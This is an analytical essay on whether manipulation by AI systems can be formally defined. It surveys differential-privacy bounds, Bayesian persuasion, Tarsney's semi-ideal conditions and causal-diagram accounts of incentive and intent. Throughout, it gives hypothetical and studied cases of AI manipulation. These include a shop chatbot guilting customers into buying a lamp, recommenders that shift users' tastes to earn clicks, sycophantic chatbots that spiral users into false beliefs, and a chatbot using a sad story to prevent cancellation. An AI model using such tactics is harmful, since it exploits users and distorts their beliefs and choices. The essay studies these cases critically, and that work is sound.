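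We also have to choose which features to include. Cohen lists ten in his chapter on the anatomy of manipulation, including whether the influence is for the influencer's own sake. If we added that feature to the table with equal weights and scored both nagging and the suit at 3 on it, nagging would rise to 57% and the suit to 33%.

One feature on either list, departing from expectations, depends on the setting. The suit scores 0 on it because everybody dresses up for interviews. Suppose the same man wears the suit to a friend's barbecue because he has heard that an investor will be there. If that raises the feature to 3 and changes nothing else, his total goes from 4 to 7, or 39%. With c at one third, he is manipulating the investor at the barbecue but not the interviewer at the office. The result changes with the setting, as we would expect from the premise that the standard does too. Here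 the setting affects whether an act is manipulation, not only whether it is wrong.

Someone could turn the expectation into a parameter by recording how people usually behave in each setting. But "what we expect" can also mean what we are entitled to expect. In an office where managers routinely make their staff doubt their own memories, gaslighting is no surprise, so a statistical measure would give it 0 on this feature and reduce its total to 15, which is still 83%. Yet many people would want gaslighting to keep the full score, because staff should be able to expect better. Justifying that score would require a judgment about how managers ought to behave.

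Cohen would probably reject any weighted sum, because he thinks the parameters of an influence can interact in countless ways. For example, exploiting a weakness may matter much more if the exploitation is also hidden. We could instead list a verdict for every combination of scores. This table would be exact and would allow for every interaction between the features. With four possible scores for each feature, it would need 4⁶ = 4,096 entries for six features and 1,048,576 for ten.

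Somebody would have to fill in the table, though. Jongepier and Klenk ask whose intuitions philosophers rely on when they say what "we" would call manipulation, since those of academics from rich Western countries may not be widely shared. The table would also draw sharp lines that the concept doesn't have. This need not be a fatal objection, because laws do the same when they set adulthood at eighteen, though nobody thinks that line existed before the law set it.

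### Doing without a definition

Some philosophers think ethics doesn't need a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them pragmatic non-definitionalists, and calls Ackerman and Cohen principled ones. Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that we can answer important normative questions about manipulation without defining it. Anne Barnhill made a similar point about applied ethics in 2022. She thinks that, for many purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the specific feature that made someone call an influence manipulative and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem.

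Cohen quotes one of Barnhill's earlier examples, in which you and your partner are discussing whether to go on a family camping trip and you don't want to go. Your partner calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and you correctly judge that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. Cohen thinks this is clearly manipulation, even though nobody has tricked you and giving in isn't a mistake. Following Barnhill's advice, we would ask whether it is fair to end a discussion by raising the children's hopes. We could agree that it isn't without settling whether to call it manipulation.

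Cluster accounts give a reason to proceed like this. As Jongepier and Klenk point out, if manipulative acts share no necessary element, there can't be one moral reason that counts against all of them. We would have to ask separately what, if anything, is wrong with sulking to get one's way and with comforting a friend.

But Gibert and Barnhill are answering ethical questions, whereas a proof that a system doesn't manipulate people has to identify manipulation. An engineer could follow Barnhill by proving something about one feature, for example that a system never misstates a price. That would be worth knowing, but users who read "this system does not manipulate" would think they had been promised much more. Cass Sunstein takes the middle position that an approximate definition is good enough for a legal right.

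### What the arguments rule out

Someone who says that manipulation has no formal definition could mean that no definition exists, that none is short enough to state, or that none is free of evaluation.

Ackerman and Cohen argue that no definition exists. If the concept's boundary is vague, every exact definition will classify some borderline influences that the concept leaves open, so none will match it perfectly. This argument doesn't depend on the concept being evaluative, since it applies equally to "bald". It also allows definitions that agree with the concept on all the clear cases.

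The evidence seems strongest for the claim that no definition is short enough to state. The long history of counterexamples supports this claim, and so does Väyrynen's point that "horse" and "red" are hard to define too. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could accept the claim, since the pattern they think learners pick up might be far too complicated to write down.

The argument against a context-free definition depends on its third premise, that no definition of manipulation is free of evaluation. Only the stronger version of McDowell's argument would establish this. People's use of "manipulative" as a criticism isn't enough, because a neutral description might still cover the same cases. Elstein and Hurka's analysis would put an evaluation in the definition but leaves open whether a neutral list could replace it. Wood's heckler and Cohen's harmless cases count against making badness part of the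 concept, though neither provides a neutral description that covers the same cases.

If the only problem with defining manipulation is the length of the definition, two engineers with different values could both improve their definitions by adding cases, and they should gradually come to agree. If classifying a case as manipulation partly requires evaluating it, they may add different cases and end up further apart.

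## Whether the size of an influence can define manipulation

Engineers who disagree about which influences are manipulative might still agree on how much each influence changes what people do. They could then limit how much a system influences people instead of sorting its influences by kind. A system that hardly affects anyone's choices can't be manipulating people very effectively, and we can measure choices without a view about what anyone ought to believe, feel or want.

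### A limit modelled on differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any output, and we could limit the effect of a message in the same way. The following definition is only a construction for the sake of argument. Pick a baseline message, such as a polite greeting that contains no advice. A system is non-manipulative if, for every listener and every choice c,

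e^−ε · Pr[c | baseline] ≤ Pr[c | message] ≤ e^ε · Pr[c | baseline]

Pr[c | message] is the probability that the listener makes choice c after receiving the system's message, and Pr[c | baseline] is the probability after the baseline message. The system can't raise or lower the probability of any choice by more than a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.5, that factor is about 1.65.

Suppose people in a river town would evacuate with probability 0.5 after the greeting and 0.9 after a true warning that the river will flood tonight. The probability of leaving rises by a factor of 1.8, but the probability of staying falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a factor of 5. The limit applies to both choices, so ε must be at least ln 5, or about 1.61, to allow the warning.

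Now suppose that a shop's chatbot tells customers it will be hurt if they leave without buying a lamp, and that this raises the probability of a purchase from 0.5 to 0.6. The probability of not buying falls from 0.5 to 0.4, a factor of 1.25, so the definition allows the nudge if ε is at least ln 1.25, or about 0.22. With ε at 0.5, the definition forbids the flood warning and allows the nudge. Changing ε could forbid both or allow both, but no value allows the warning and forbids the nudge.

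Small effects can also add up. If a million customers see the chatbot's message, the shop sells 100,000 more lamps. If the chatbot sends one customer five such messages, each of which multiplies her odds of buying by 1.5, the probability that she buys rises from 50% to about 88%. Yet each message stays within an ε of 0.5 compared with the one before.

Even a measure of size that separated the warning from the nudge would not separate a true warning from a hoax with the same effect. Suppose a hoaxer sends the flood warning on a dry night. The residents can't tell the difference, so they again evacuate with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. Any formula whose only inputs are those two probabilities will give the same result for the hoax as for the true warning.

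In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) similarly criticise earlier work on recommender systems that equated manipulation with "any significant change in preference". People change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps its readers informed. They also mention programs that choose the order of maths exercises. These programs are supposed to change what students believe.

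### What "every listener" costs

Differential privacy was attractive as a model because a definition of manipulation that holds for every listener would need no information about the audience. But requiring a definition to hold for every listener is a much stronger condition than it sounds.

In mathematical terms, a listener is any rule that turns messages into choices. Some of these rules are absurd. One listener might evacuate whenever a message contains the word "river", even if the message is about a fishing trip. Let M be the system's message and B the baseline message, either of which may involve some randomness. Take any set W of messages, and imagine a listener who says "yes" if the message is in W and "no" otherwise. The probability that this listener says "yes" to the system is simply Pr[M ∈ W], so the definition requires that

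Pr[M ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[B ∈ W]

and also the same inequality with M and B swapped. There is a listener like this for every set W, so both inequalities must hold for every set of messages. The reverse is true as well. The messages that would lead a given listener to a given choice form a set, so if the inequalities hold for every set, they hold for that listener. (For listeners who partly choose at random, we can average over their coin flips.) Limiting the effect on every possible listener is therefore the same as limiting the messages, and the listeners drop out of the definition.

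*Differentially Private Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) imposes a condition of this form on a sender who uses signals to persuade. The condition must hold for every subset of signals. Its purpose is to keep the facts behind the signals private rather than to protect anyone from persuasion.

This means the system's output must stay close to the baseline's. If the baseline is always the same greeting, the system can only send that greeting, however large ε is, because sending any other message would raise its probability from zero. If the baseline includes a flood warning on 1% of nights, then with ε at 0.5 the system can issue a warning on at most 1.65% of the nights when a flood is coming.

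Research on privacy has similar results. *Effects of Privacy-Inducing Noise on Welfare and Influence of Referendum Systems* (2022) observes that a voting rule with no randomness can satisfy differential privacy only if it gives the same result however people vote. In local differential privacy, people add noise to their own data before sending it to anyone, and *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) explains that each person's message must then be "almost independent" of the data behind it. This helps to hide the data, but a flood warning has to depend on the river to be useful.

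There is a formal definition that can be applied without information about the audience, once someone has chosen ε and the baseline. But it doesn't define manipulation, because a system that meets it can hardly help anyone.

We could instead restrict the listeners, for example to people who respond as the residents of this town do. That would let the system mention the river, but we would need to know about the residents. The true warning would also still require a larger ε than the chatbot's nudge. To allow the warning and forbid the nudge, we have to compare people's choices with something other than what they would have done anyway.

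### The prosecutor and the judge

An example from economics shows that the size of an effect is little help in judging whether an influence is manipulative, even when the person influenced reasons correctly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who must convict or acquit, and who considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one. She and the prosecutor know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. He can choose which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result.

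With no evidence, the judge always acquits, since each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. But the prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and each innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, so an incriminated defendant is guilty with probability 1/2. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts when the odds are even, so she convicts all 60. She reasons correctly, and she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

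The judge reaches the right verdict for 70 defendants, the 30 who are guilty and the 40 she acquits. She would also have been right about 70 if she had seen no evidence and acquitted everyone. The prosecutor has changed 60 verdicts without making her more accurate.

The size of an influence depends on how we measure it. The conviction rate rises from 0% to 60%. But the judge thinks that 60 defendants are guilty with probability 0.5 and that the other 40 are certainly innocent, so her average estimate of guilt is still 0.3. If we measured influence by the change in average belief, the prosecutor would have had none. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that correct reasoning requires only that this average stay the same, so someone who controls the evidence can produce any distribution of beliefs that has that average.

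It is debatable whether the prosecutor is manipulating the judge. He doesn't bypass or damage her reasoning, and he hides neither his method nor his aim. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, thinks a charge of manipulation is harder to sustain when the target knows that the other person will hold evidence back, as we expect of advocates. But Kamenica and Gentzkow write of a sender who intends "manipulating her action for his own benefit", and the prosecutor fits Klenk's description of someone who doesn't care whether his method reveals the target's reasons. Breakey's point also rests partly on a forewarned person's ability to look for other sources or decline to engage. The judge can do neither, because she has to decide each case on whatever evidence the prosecutor gives her, so her knowledge of the design may excuse him less than it first seems to.

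The figure of 60% doesn't help us decide whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge. Suppose he lies and tells her that his test never incriminates an innocent person. She convicts the same 60 people, but now he is deceiving her. Or suppose that in another court 60% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts only if she is at least 90% sure. Without evidence, she acquits everyone. If an investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts the 60% who are guilty. Nobody would call that manipulation, yet the conviction rate again rises from 0% to 60%.

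### Comparison with a reference deliberator

A more promising approach is to compare what people do with what they would do if they reasoned well. Let p be the probability of a choice after the baseline message, p′ the probability after the system's message, and r the probability that a reference deliberator would make the same choice. We could call a message manipulative if

|p′ − r| > |p − r|

so that it leaves people further from the reference deliberator than they were before. This inequality has the same form as the one for Jones's anger, with r in place of the ideal amount of anger.

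We also have to say what the reference deliberator knows. The table gives invented values of r for a deliberator who has only the message and for one who has all the facts.

| Message | p | p′ | r with only the message | r with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flood warning | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Hoax flood warning | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Chatbot's plea to buy a lamp | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

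Both versions classify the true warning and the chatbot's plea correctly. The warning moves residents to within 0.05 of the reference deliberator. The plea contains no information about lamps, so it moves customers away from what they would choose if they reasoned well. But a deliberator who knows only what the hoaxer says would evacuate too, so the first version implies that the hoax isn't manipulative.

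The first version also misses the selective use of true statements when good reasoning doesn't protect against it. It would catch an example that Carroll and colleagues mention, telling someone about real, recent plane crashes to keep them off a plane. That works mainly on people who overestimate the danger, so comparing them with a good reasoner would reveal the problem. But the judge is already a good reasoner, so p′ and r are equal, and the prosecutor passes the test however he designs his investigation.

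Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated something similar over a long conversation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). In each of 100 rounds, a simulated user expresses an opinion about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. If it is being sycophantic, it picks the one that best supports the opinion the user just expressed. The user starts out 50% sure of each answer and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

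Restricting the chatbot to true reports made this less common but didn't prevent it. Telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced the risk without removing it, even when every report was true. Chandra and colleagues compare this to the prosecutor and the judge, though the chatbot isn't trying to convince the user of anything in particular. In the vaccine example, it keeps mentioning severe allergic reactions to someone who has said she is worried about the flu shot. An ideal reasoner with only these messages can end up just as mistaken as she does, so comparing her with that reasoner may not reveal a problem. The reference deliberator therefore needs information beyond what the system provided.

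### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024) develops a version of this idea in which the reference deliberator is the target herself. He defines a statement as manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the addressee's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under these conditions, someone has presented her with all the available information relevant to the choice, and she has had adequate time to deliberate, given how difficult the choice is. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. He defines deception in the same way, but with beliefs instead of behaviour.

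The conditions are only semi-ideal because Tarsney doesn't assume that the person draws the right conclusions from what she reads, or even reasons well. He wants it to be possible to put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they think. He also asks what she would endorse for her actual circumstances, not what she would do once informed. After reading everything about a drug, she would have no reason to consult a doctor, but she might still think that her uninformed self should.

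Tarsney deliberately avoids an objective standard. A system judged by whether it leads people to justified beliefs and good choices could pass while hiding evidence about the side effects of vaccines, so that people correctly believe vaccines are generally safe. It could also pass while exaggerating the short-term benefits of exercise. Under such a standard, the system's developers or regulators would be imposing their own beliefs and values on everyone else. Tarsney instead requires the system to respect what each person would think if she were better informed.

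Tarsney's definition handles the flood cases well, since residents who knew all the facts would endorse leaving on the night of the flood and staying at home on the night of the hoax. But it makes almost no use of the size of the effect. For beliefs, he suggests a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For choices, he offers only a ranking. A statement is manipulative if it tends, even slightly, to make the addressee choose an option that she would regard, under semi-ideal conditions, as worse than the one she would otherwise have chosen.

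The judge's case shows that "tends to" needs more explanation. If the prosecutor never runs the better tests, nobody has their results, so the judge would have nothing more to read under semi-ideal conditions and would not object to her verdicts. If the missing evidence is on file somewhere, she would approve of 30 of the convictions and regret the other 30, so the investigation moves her towards the verdict she would endorse as often as it moves her away.

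### Objections to judging by the outcome

Tarsney judges a statement by its effect on people, not by how it produces that effect. In an example from Barnhill, a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine. By Tarsney's standard, she isn't manipulating him with respect to that choice if he would endorse taking the medicine after reading everything about his heart. But many people would say she is manipulating him for his own good. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses the term "process harm" for harm in how someone is persuaded, and argues that deception always involves a lot of process harm because deception bypasses people's capacity for rational decisions.

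Lawmakers have tried to combine the two approaches. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) quotes the European Parliament's 2023 draft of a ban on manipulative AI techniques. The draft covered techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, thereby lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

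Tarsney replies that tests of process condemn too much. If an adviser is so reliable that people follow its advice without thinking, one could say that it bypasses their deliberation, but they may be better off for it. That is a good reason not to forbid every influence that bypasses deliberation, but it doesn't show that the process is irrelevant. The nurse's patient could reasonably resent the flirting even if he is glad he took the medicine.

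The definition also covers honest mistakes. If a station's website shows last year's timetable and you miss your train, the website has moved you away from the choice you would endorse, but few people would call that manipulation. In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger (2026) similarly objects that Tarsney's definition of deception includes simple and less dangerous cases and doesn't fit our intuitions about strategic deception. Berger would add conditions about the system's own states, provided those states work roughly as beliefs and desires do. Tarsney could accept the point about the timetable, because he isn't trying to match ordinary usage. He wants a stricter standard for AI than we apply to each other, and says we should be willing to broaden these concepts to get one.

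The surgeon's choice of words is harder for Tarsney to set aside, because even a complete file has to put one figure first. Suppose that after reading everything and thinking for a week, a patient would still endorse the operation if her file began with "90% survive" and refuse it if the file began with "10% die". Then there is no single answer to what she would endorse. Tarsney can't reply that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same decision, because he doesn't assume that she reasons well. Assuming that would require a standard of good reasoning, which the semi-ideal conditions were meant to avoid.

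Tarsney also admits that testing a system would be impractical. We would have to compare people's choices before they see its output, after they see it, and under semi-ideal conditions, for many people and many choices. He estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work for a single model and calls it "not remotely realistic to do at scale". He therefore proposes training other AI systems to predict when a statement will mislead people and to add the missing context. Those predictions could be useful, but they would be estimates, and any proof that relied on them would be only as reliable as they were.

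### The standard as a parameter

Every version that allows the flood warning and forbids the hoax contains something like r. Needing a parameter doesn't by itself make a definition defective, since differential privacy also can't be applied to a case until someone chooses ε. Once we know r for a group of people and a set of choices, and how those people respond to messages, we could in principle prove that a system never moves them further from r.

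But r is much harder to specify than ε, which is a single number. r needs a value for each person and each choice, and that value may change as new information becomes available. Setting r = 0.5 for the lamp assumes that the customers have no particular need for one. If they would buy it with probability 0.7 after careful thought, the chatbot's plea moves them closer to r and is no longer manipulative under the definition.

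Tarsney's proposal does leave its author less of this to decide. The author must say which information is relevant and how much time is adequate, but the rest depends on the target's own values, and what she would endorse is a question about her psychology. This bears on the third premise of the argument against a context-free definition, that no fixed, non-evaluative description captures how the standard for influencing people varies. "What she would endorse after reading everything and thinking it over" is one description that applies to everybody and gives different answers for different people. If it fitted our judgements about manipulation, it would be strong evidence against the premise. The cases of the nurse and the timetable suggest that it doesn't fit them, at least not without further conditions.

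Even if Tarsney's definition did fit, it would not be context-free in the strictest sense, because applying it requires knowing who the target is. If the surgeon's "10% die" leads two patients to refuse an operation, then by this definition she has manipulated a patient only if that patient would endorse having the operation after reading everything.

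## Causal definitions built from incentives, intent and baselines

A website that still shows last year's timetable can make people miss their trains, but its owners gain nothing when they do. If that is why the website isn't manipulating anyone, a definition of manipulation needs a condition about why a system influences people, as well as how much it influences them. Computer scientists have tried to state such conditions using causal models, which represent what a system can affect and how its reward depends on those effects.

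### Incentives in a causal diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses AI systems with causal influence diagrams. Arrows between a diagram's nodes show what directly affects what, and they never form a loop. Decision nodes represent the system's choices, utility nodes represent the quantities its training maximises, and structure nodes represent other facts, such as a user's opinions.

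Suppose a recommender chooses which of two posts a user sees today. Tomorrow's post is fixed, and the system's reward is the expected number of clicks over both days. Post A gets 0.5 expected clicks and doesn't change the user's taste, so tomorrow's post also gets 0.5. Post B gets 0.4, but it shifts the user's taste so that tomorrow's post gets 0.9. The totals are 1.0 for A and 1.3 for B, so a system that maximises its reward shows B.

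In the diagram, one arrow runs from the choice of post to today's clicks. Another runs from the choice to the user's taste, and a third from her taste to tomorrow's clicks. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X by asking whether the system's reward would change if it could control X separately from everything else that its decision affects. The system has the incentive if, for every optimal way of deciding, there is some decision d for which

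E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

U is the total reward, and E is its expected value given what the system observes. U(X_d) is the total reward if the system makes its actual decision but X takes the value it would have had under decision d. In this example, the system shows B, X is the user's taste, and d is showing A. If showing B had the same effect on her taste as showing A, the total would be 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 instead of 1.3, so the system has an incentive to control her taste.

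*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) had argued that engineers could read such incentives off the diagram. The 2021 paper proves a rule for doing so when there is a single decision. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, no choice of numbers could create the incentive, so an engineer could prove that a system has no incentive to control its users' tastes without knowing how strongly any user responds to anything.

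The proof depends on the diagram being correct, and Everitt and colleagues point out that someone has to know the causal relationships to draw it. The diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is. Suppose B raised tomorrow's clicks only to 0.55. B's total would be 0.95, so the system would show A. The system would still have an incentive to control the user's taste, because combining A's clicks today with B's effect on her taste would give 1.05. But it wouldn't act on that incentive, and it would be odd to accuse it of manipulating her.

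### The same diagram for a tutor

With different labels, the same example describes a mathematics tutor that chooses an exercise and whose reward is the expected number of correct answers over two days. Exercise A is routine and teaches the student nothing that would help tomorrow, so her chance of a correct answer is 0.5 on both days. Exercise B is harder, so her chance today is 0.4, but it teaches her a method that raises tomorrow's chance to 0.9.

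The arrows and numbers are the same as before, with the student's understanding in place of the user's taste. The tutor chooses B and has an instrumental control incentive on the student's understanding. Many people would suspect the recommender of manipulating its user, but hardly anyone would suspect the tutor of manipulating the student. A definition that used only the diagram and the numbers would have to classify both cases the same way.

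A definition that used the labels, counting control of someone's taste as manipulation but not control of her understanding, could misclassify some cases. A user may be grateful to a recommender that gave her a taste for chamber music, and a tutor could raise test scores by teaching tricks for guessing the answer. To sort these cases, we would have to decide which changes are good for people.

The same difficulty affects attempts to remove the incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Post B would then earn 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and post A would earn 1.0, so the recommender would show A. If the tutor were redesigned this way, it would earn no reward for anything the student learned, so it would set her the routine exercise. Engineers would have to decide whether they wanted the system to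 change people before deciding whether to remove the incentive.

### From incentives to intentions

Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe possible definitions of manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They propose using causal influence diagrams to identify incentives, but say it is often unclear which nodes to draw. For example, there may be no clean boundary between a person's preferences and her beliefs, and an AI system may represent the world in quite different terms. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) further develops this family of models, but someone still has to choose the variables, even in a more flexible diagram.

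Carroll and colleagues add that incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system with random settings could, with extremely low probability, behave very manipulatively, while a system with an incentive to manipulate might never discover the strategy that would be rewarded. Looking only at the objective can also miss the source of manipulation, since a language model may learn manipulative phrases by imitating people who used them.

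Intent is supposed to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires it. Without this requirement, a system that tries actions at random while it is learning could count as manipulative because it sent one harmful, covert message that its objective happened to reward. Carroll and colleagues think that would be too lax. They say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. However, they report that researchers don't agree on what such an understanding requires or how much intent would be enough.

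Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a more exact test of intention. An agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to do better. To test whether it also intended to affect some variable, we suppose that the variable would take the same value whatever the agent did. If some alternative would then be at least as good, affecting the variable was part of its reason for acting.

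Suppose the user's taste will shift tomorrow as B would shift it, whichever post she sees. Showing A would then give 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 clicks, more than B's 1.3, so the recommender would no longer have a reason to show B. It was therefore showing B in order to affect her taste. In the version where B raises tomorrow's clicks only to 0.55, the system shows A. If her taste tomorrow were as A would leave it, whichever post she saw, A would still be better, giving 1.0 clicks to B's 0.9. So that system has an incentive to control her taste but no intention to affect it.

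The full definition has to cover agents with several aims. If either of two results would justify an action, fixing one leaves the other as a reason to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a minimal set of variables that, when all are fixed, removes the reason for the action. To intend a particular outcome, such as a taste for angry posts, the agent must also consider that outcome possible and expect no other possible outcome to be better.

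Value judgements can enter this definition through the choice of alternatives. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He assigns 10 to each life, −10.5 to ruined shoes and −1 to the trouble of saving anyone, so he saves George (a total of 9) rather than Tom and Jim (8.5). If we compare saving George only with doing nothing, the definition implies that he intended to save George but not that he intended to protect his shoes. To conclude that he also intended to protect his shoes, they include the "moral" choice of saving Tom and Jim among the alternatives.

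The result can also depend on which variables the model contains. In a version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits one man and stops before killing five others. The agent intended the man's death if the model has a single variable for the hit and the death, but intended only the hit if the model has a separate variable for each. Similarly, a company that left its users' loneliness out of the model would never find that its program intended to make them lonely.

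### Foreseen side effects and access to the system

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) adapts a different set of conditions from criminal law for software. A system directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and either aims at the result or had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause it.

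The last alternative makes Ashton's definition much broader than Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. Suppose B gets 0.6 clicks today, makes the user anxious, and leaves tomorrow's clicks at 0.5. The system shows B because its total of 1.1 clicks is more than A's 1.0, and would show it even if she were going to be anxious anyway. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, the system doesn't intend her anxiety, but under Ashton's it does if it can detect anxiety and expects A to be less likely to cause it. Ashton admits that a system trying to minimise bad outcomes would need to balance this against its task, since a very safe self-driving car might otherwise never leave the garage.

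Ashton also defines oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent considers almost certain. In a standard legal example, someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows that they almost certainly will if it explodes. A second paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton 2021), proposes a way to add oblique intent to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework. Anyone using the extended framework to define manipulation would have to decide whether a foreseen side effect is enough to count as manipulation. The tutor may be almost certain that a hard exercise will frustrate the student, but assigning the exercise is hardly manipulation.

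These tests require a lot of information about the system. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test requires the probabilities the system assigns to the possible results of each action and how much it values each result. Ashton's requires the system's own causal model and estimates, because what the system foresees may differ from what an informed observer would expect. Ashton sees an advantage over cases with human defendants, since we can inspect an algorithm. But some algorithms learn which actions lead to high reward without explicitly predicting what those actions will cause. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that language models' models of the world are often implicit and hard to read. They hope research on interpreting a system's internal states will help.

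We might be able to test for intent without inspecting the system, by changing its environment. Carroll and colleagues describe work by Kenton and co-authors that identifies agents roughly as systems that would adapt if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose we made the user's taste immune to B and let the recommender learn this. If it had been showing B to shift her taste, it should switch to A. The switch would be good evidence of intent, but this test is easier to run with simulated users than with real ones.

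Recent work also attributes intent based on factors outside the system's internal states. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates a definition by Ward and co-authors that closely resembles Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, and applies it to the system's design, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) would let us attribute intentions to an AI system based on its designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intentions or the system's foreseeable effects. These criteria can lead to different conclusions. If the recommender's designers wanted only clicks, they didn't intend to change anyone's taste, but the change may have been easy to foresee.

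However we establish intent, it doesn't separate the recommender from the tutor, because each chooses B in order to change someone. Klenk's account, which *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies to automated systems, is based on whether an influencer cares about revealing reasons. This might separate the two, since exercise B helps the student by showing her why a method works, whereas post B may not reveal any reasons. But if the tutor's reward counts only correct answers, the tutor would still be grouped with the recommender under Klenk's account. It would teach her a guessing trick whenever that worked better, so it chose the exercise that reveals reasons only because that exercise was also effective.

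### How much people have to know

The tutor and the recommender might also differ in how open they are. Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The simplest way to measure this is to ask them. But people can be mistaken about how a system works, and asking whether it changed them may encourage them to say yes. Another proposal is to measure how well they understand the system, perhaps by testing whether they can predict what it will do, though even the designers of a complex recommender might do badly on such a test.

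Users may be unaware of how a system makes decisions, how it was trained or that it is operating at all. Carroll and colleagues say it seems "difficult to provide a context-independent answer" to how unaware they must be. They don't prove that no such answer exists, but the tutor example shows why one would be hard to find. A student doesn't usually know why she has been given a particular exercise, and we don't expect the tutor to explain its selection rule first. We might expect more explanation from a recommender that chooses political posts.

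Carroll and colleagues still think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They regard influence that people know about as persuasion if those people agree to it and as coercion if they don't. On this view, the teenager who nags a parent for a phone would be coercing the parent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) uses incentives, intent and covertness to explain "purposefully manipulative techniques", without requiring harm. The tutor could also meet all three conditions if the student didn't know how the tutor was trying to change her.

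### Harm and moving stories

If manipulation had to be harmful, the tutor would not count as a manipulator, but we would then need to define harm. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal by Richens and co-authors that an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. They say the main difficulty is separating harmful influence from neutral and beneficial influence, which requires value judgements. Even the usual examples of beneficial manipulation can be disputed. Registering people as organ donors unless they opt out greatly increases registrations, but arguably harms them by relying on inertia instead of their deliberation.

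In 2021, Kenton and co-authors proposed an early definition of manipulation for language agents that includes particular kinds of harm. According to Carroll and colleagues, it requires that the person's response benefits the system in some way, and that the person's deliberation is bypassed, their mental state is faulty, or they face repercussions. It doesn't require intent. Kenton and co-authors suggested using the system's objective to determine whether it benefits. That would be straightforward for a chatbot whose objective is high ratings, but less so for one that learned a manipulative phrase by imitation.

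Kenton and co-authors acknowledged that their definition might also cover a harmless story that plays on the emotions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a sad story, cries at the end and gives it five stars. The rating benefits the chatbot, and the story may have moved her without engaging her deliberation. An exception for fiction would help, but it would make the definition depend on the setting. It would also excuse too much, since a chatbot could tell a user a sad story about itself to stop her from cancelling her subscription.

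*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a manipulator deliberately circumvents or depreciates the target's capacity to reason. The requested story probably doesn't do this, since readers can enjoy crying over it and still think clearly about it. But the definition still needs a standard for good reasoning, which a causal model doesn't supply.

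### What would have happened anyway

Any claim that a system changed someone for the worse needs a baseline, and a crude one is the person's state before the system influenced her. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) consider this baseline in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, but point out that people's preferences routinely change without a recommender. They therefore try to estimate "natural" preference shifts, meaning how a user's preferences would have developed without the recommender. They approximate these shifts by estimating how those preferences would have changed if the user had seen random recommendations.

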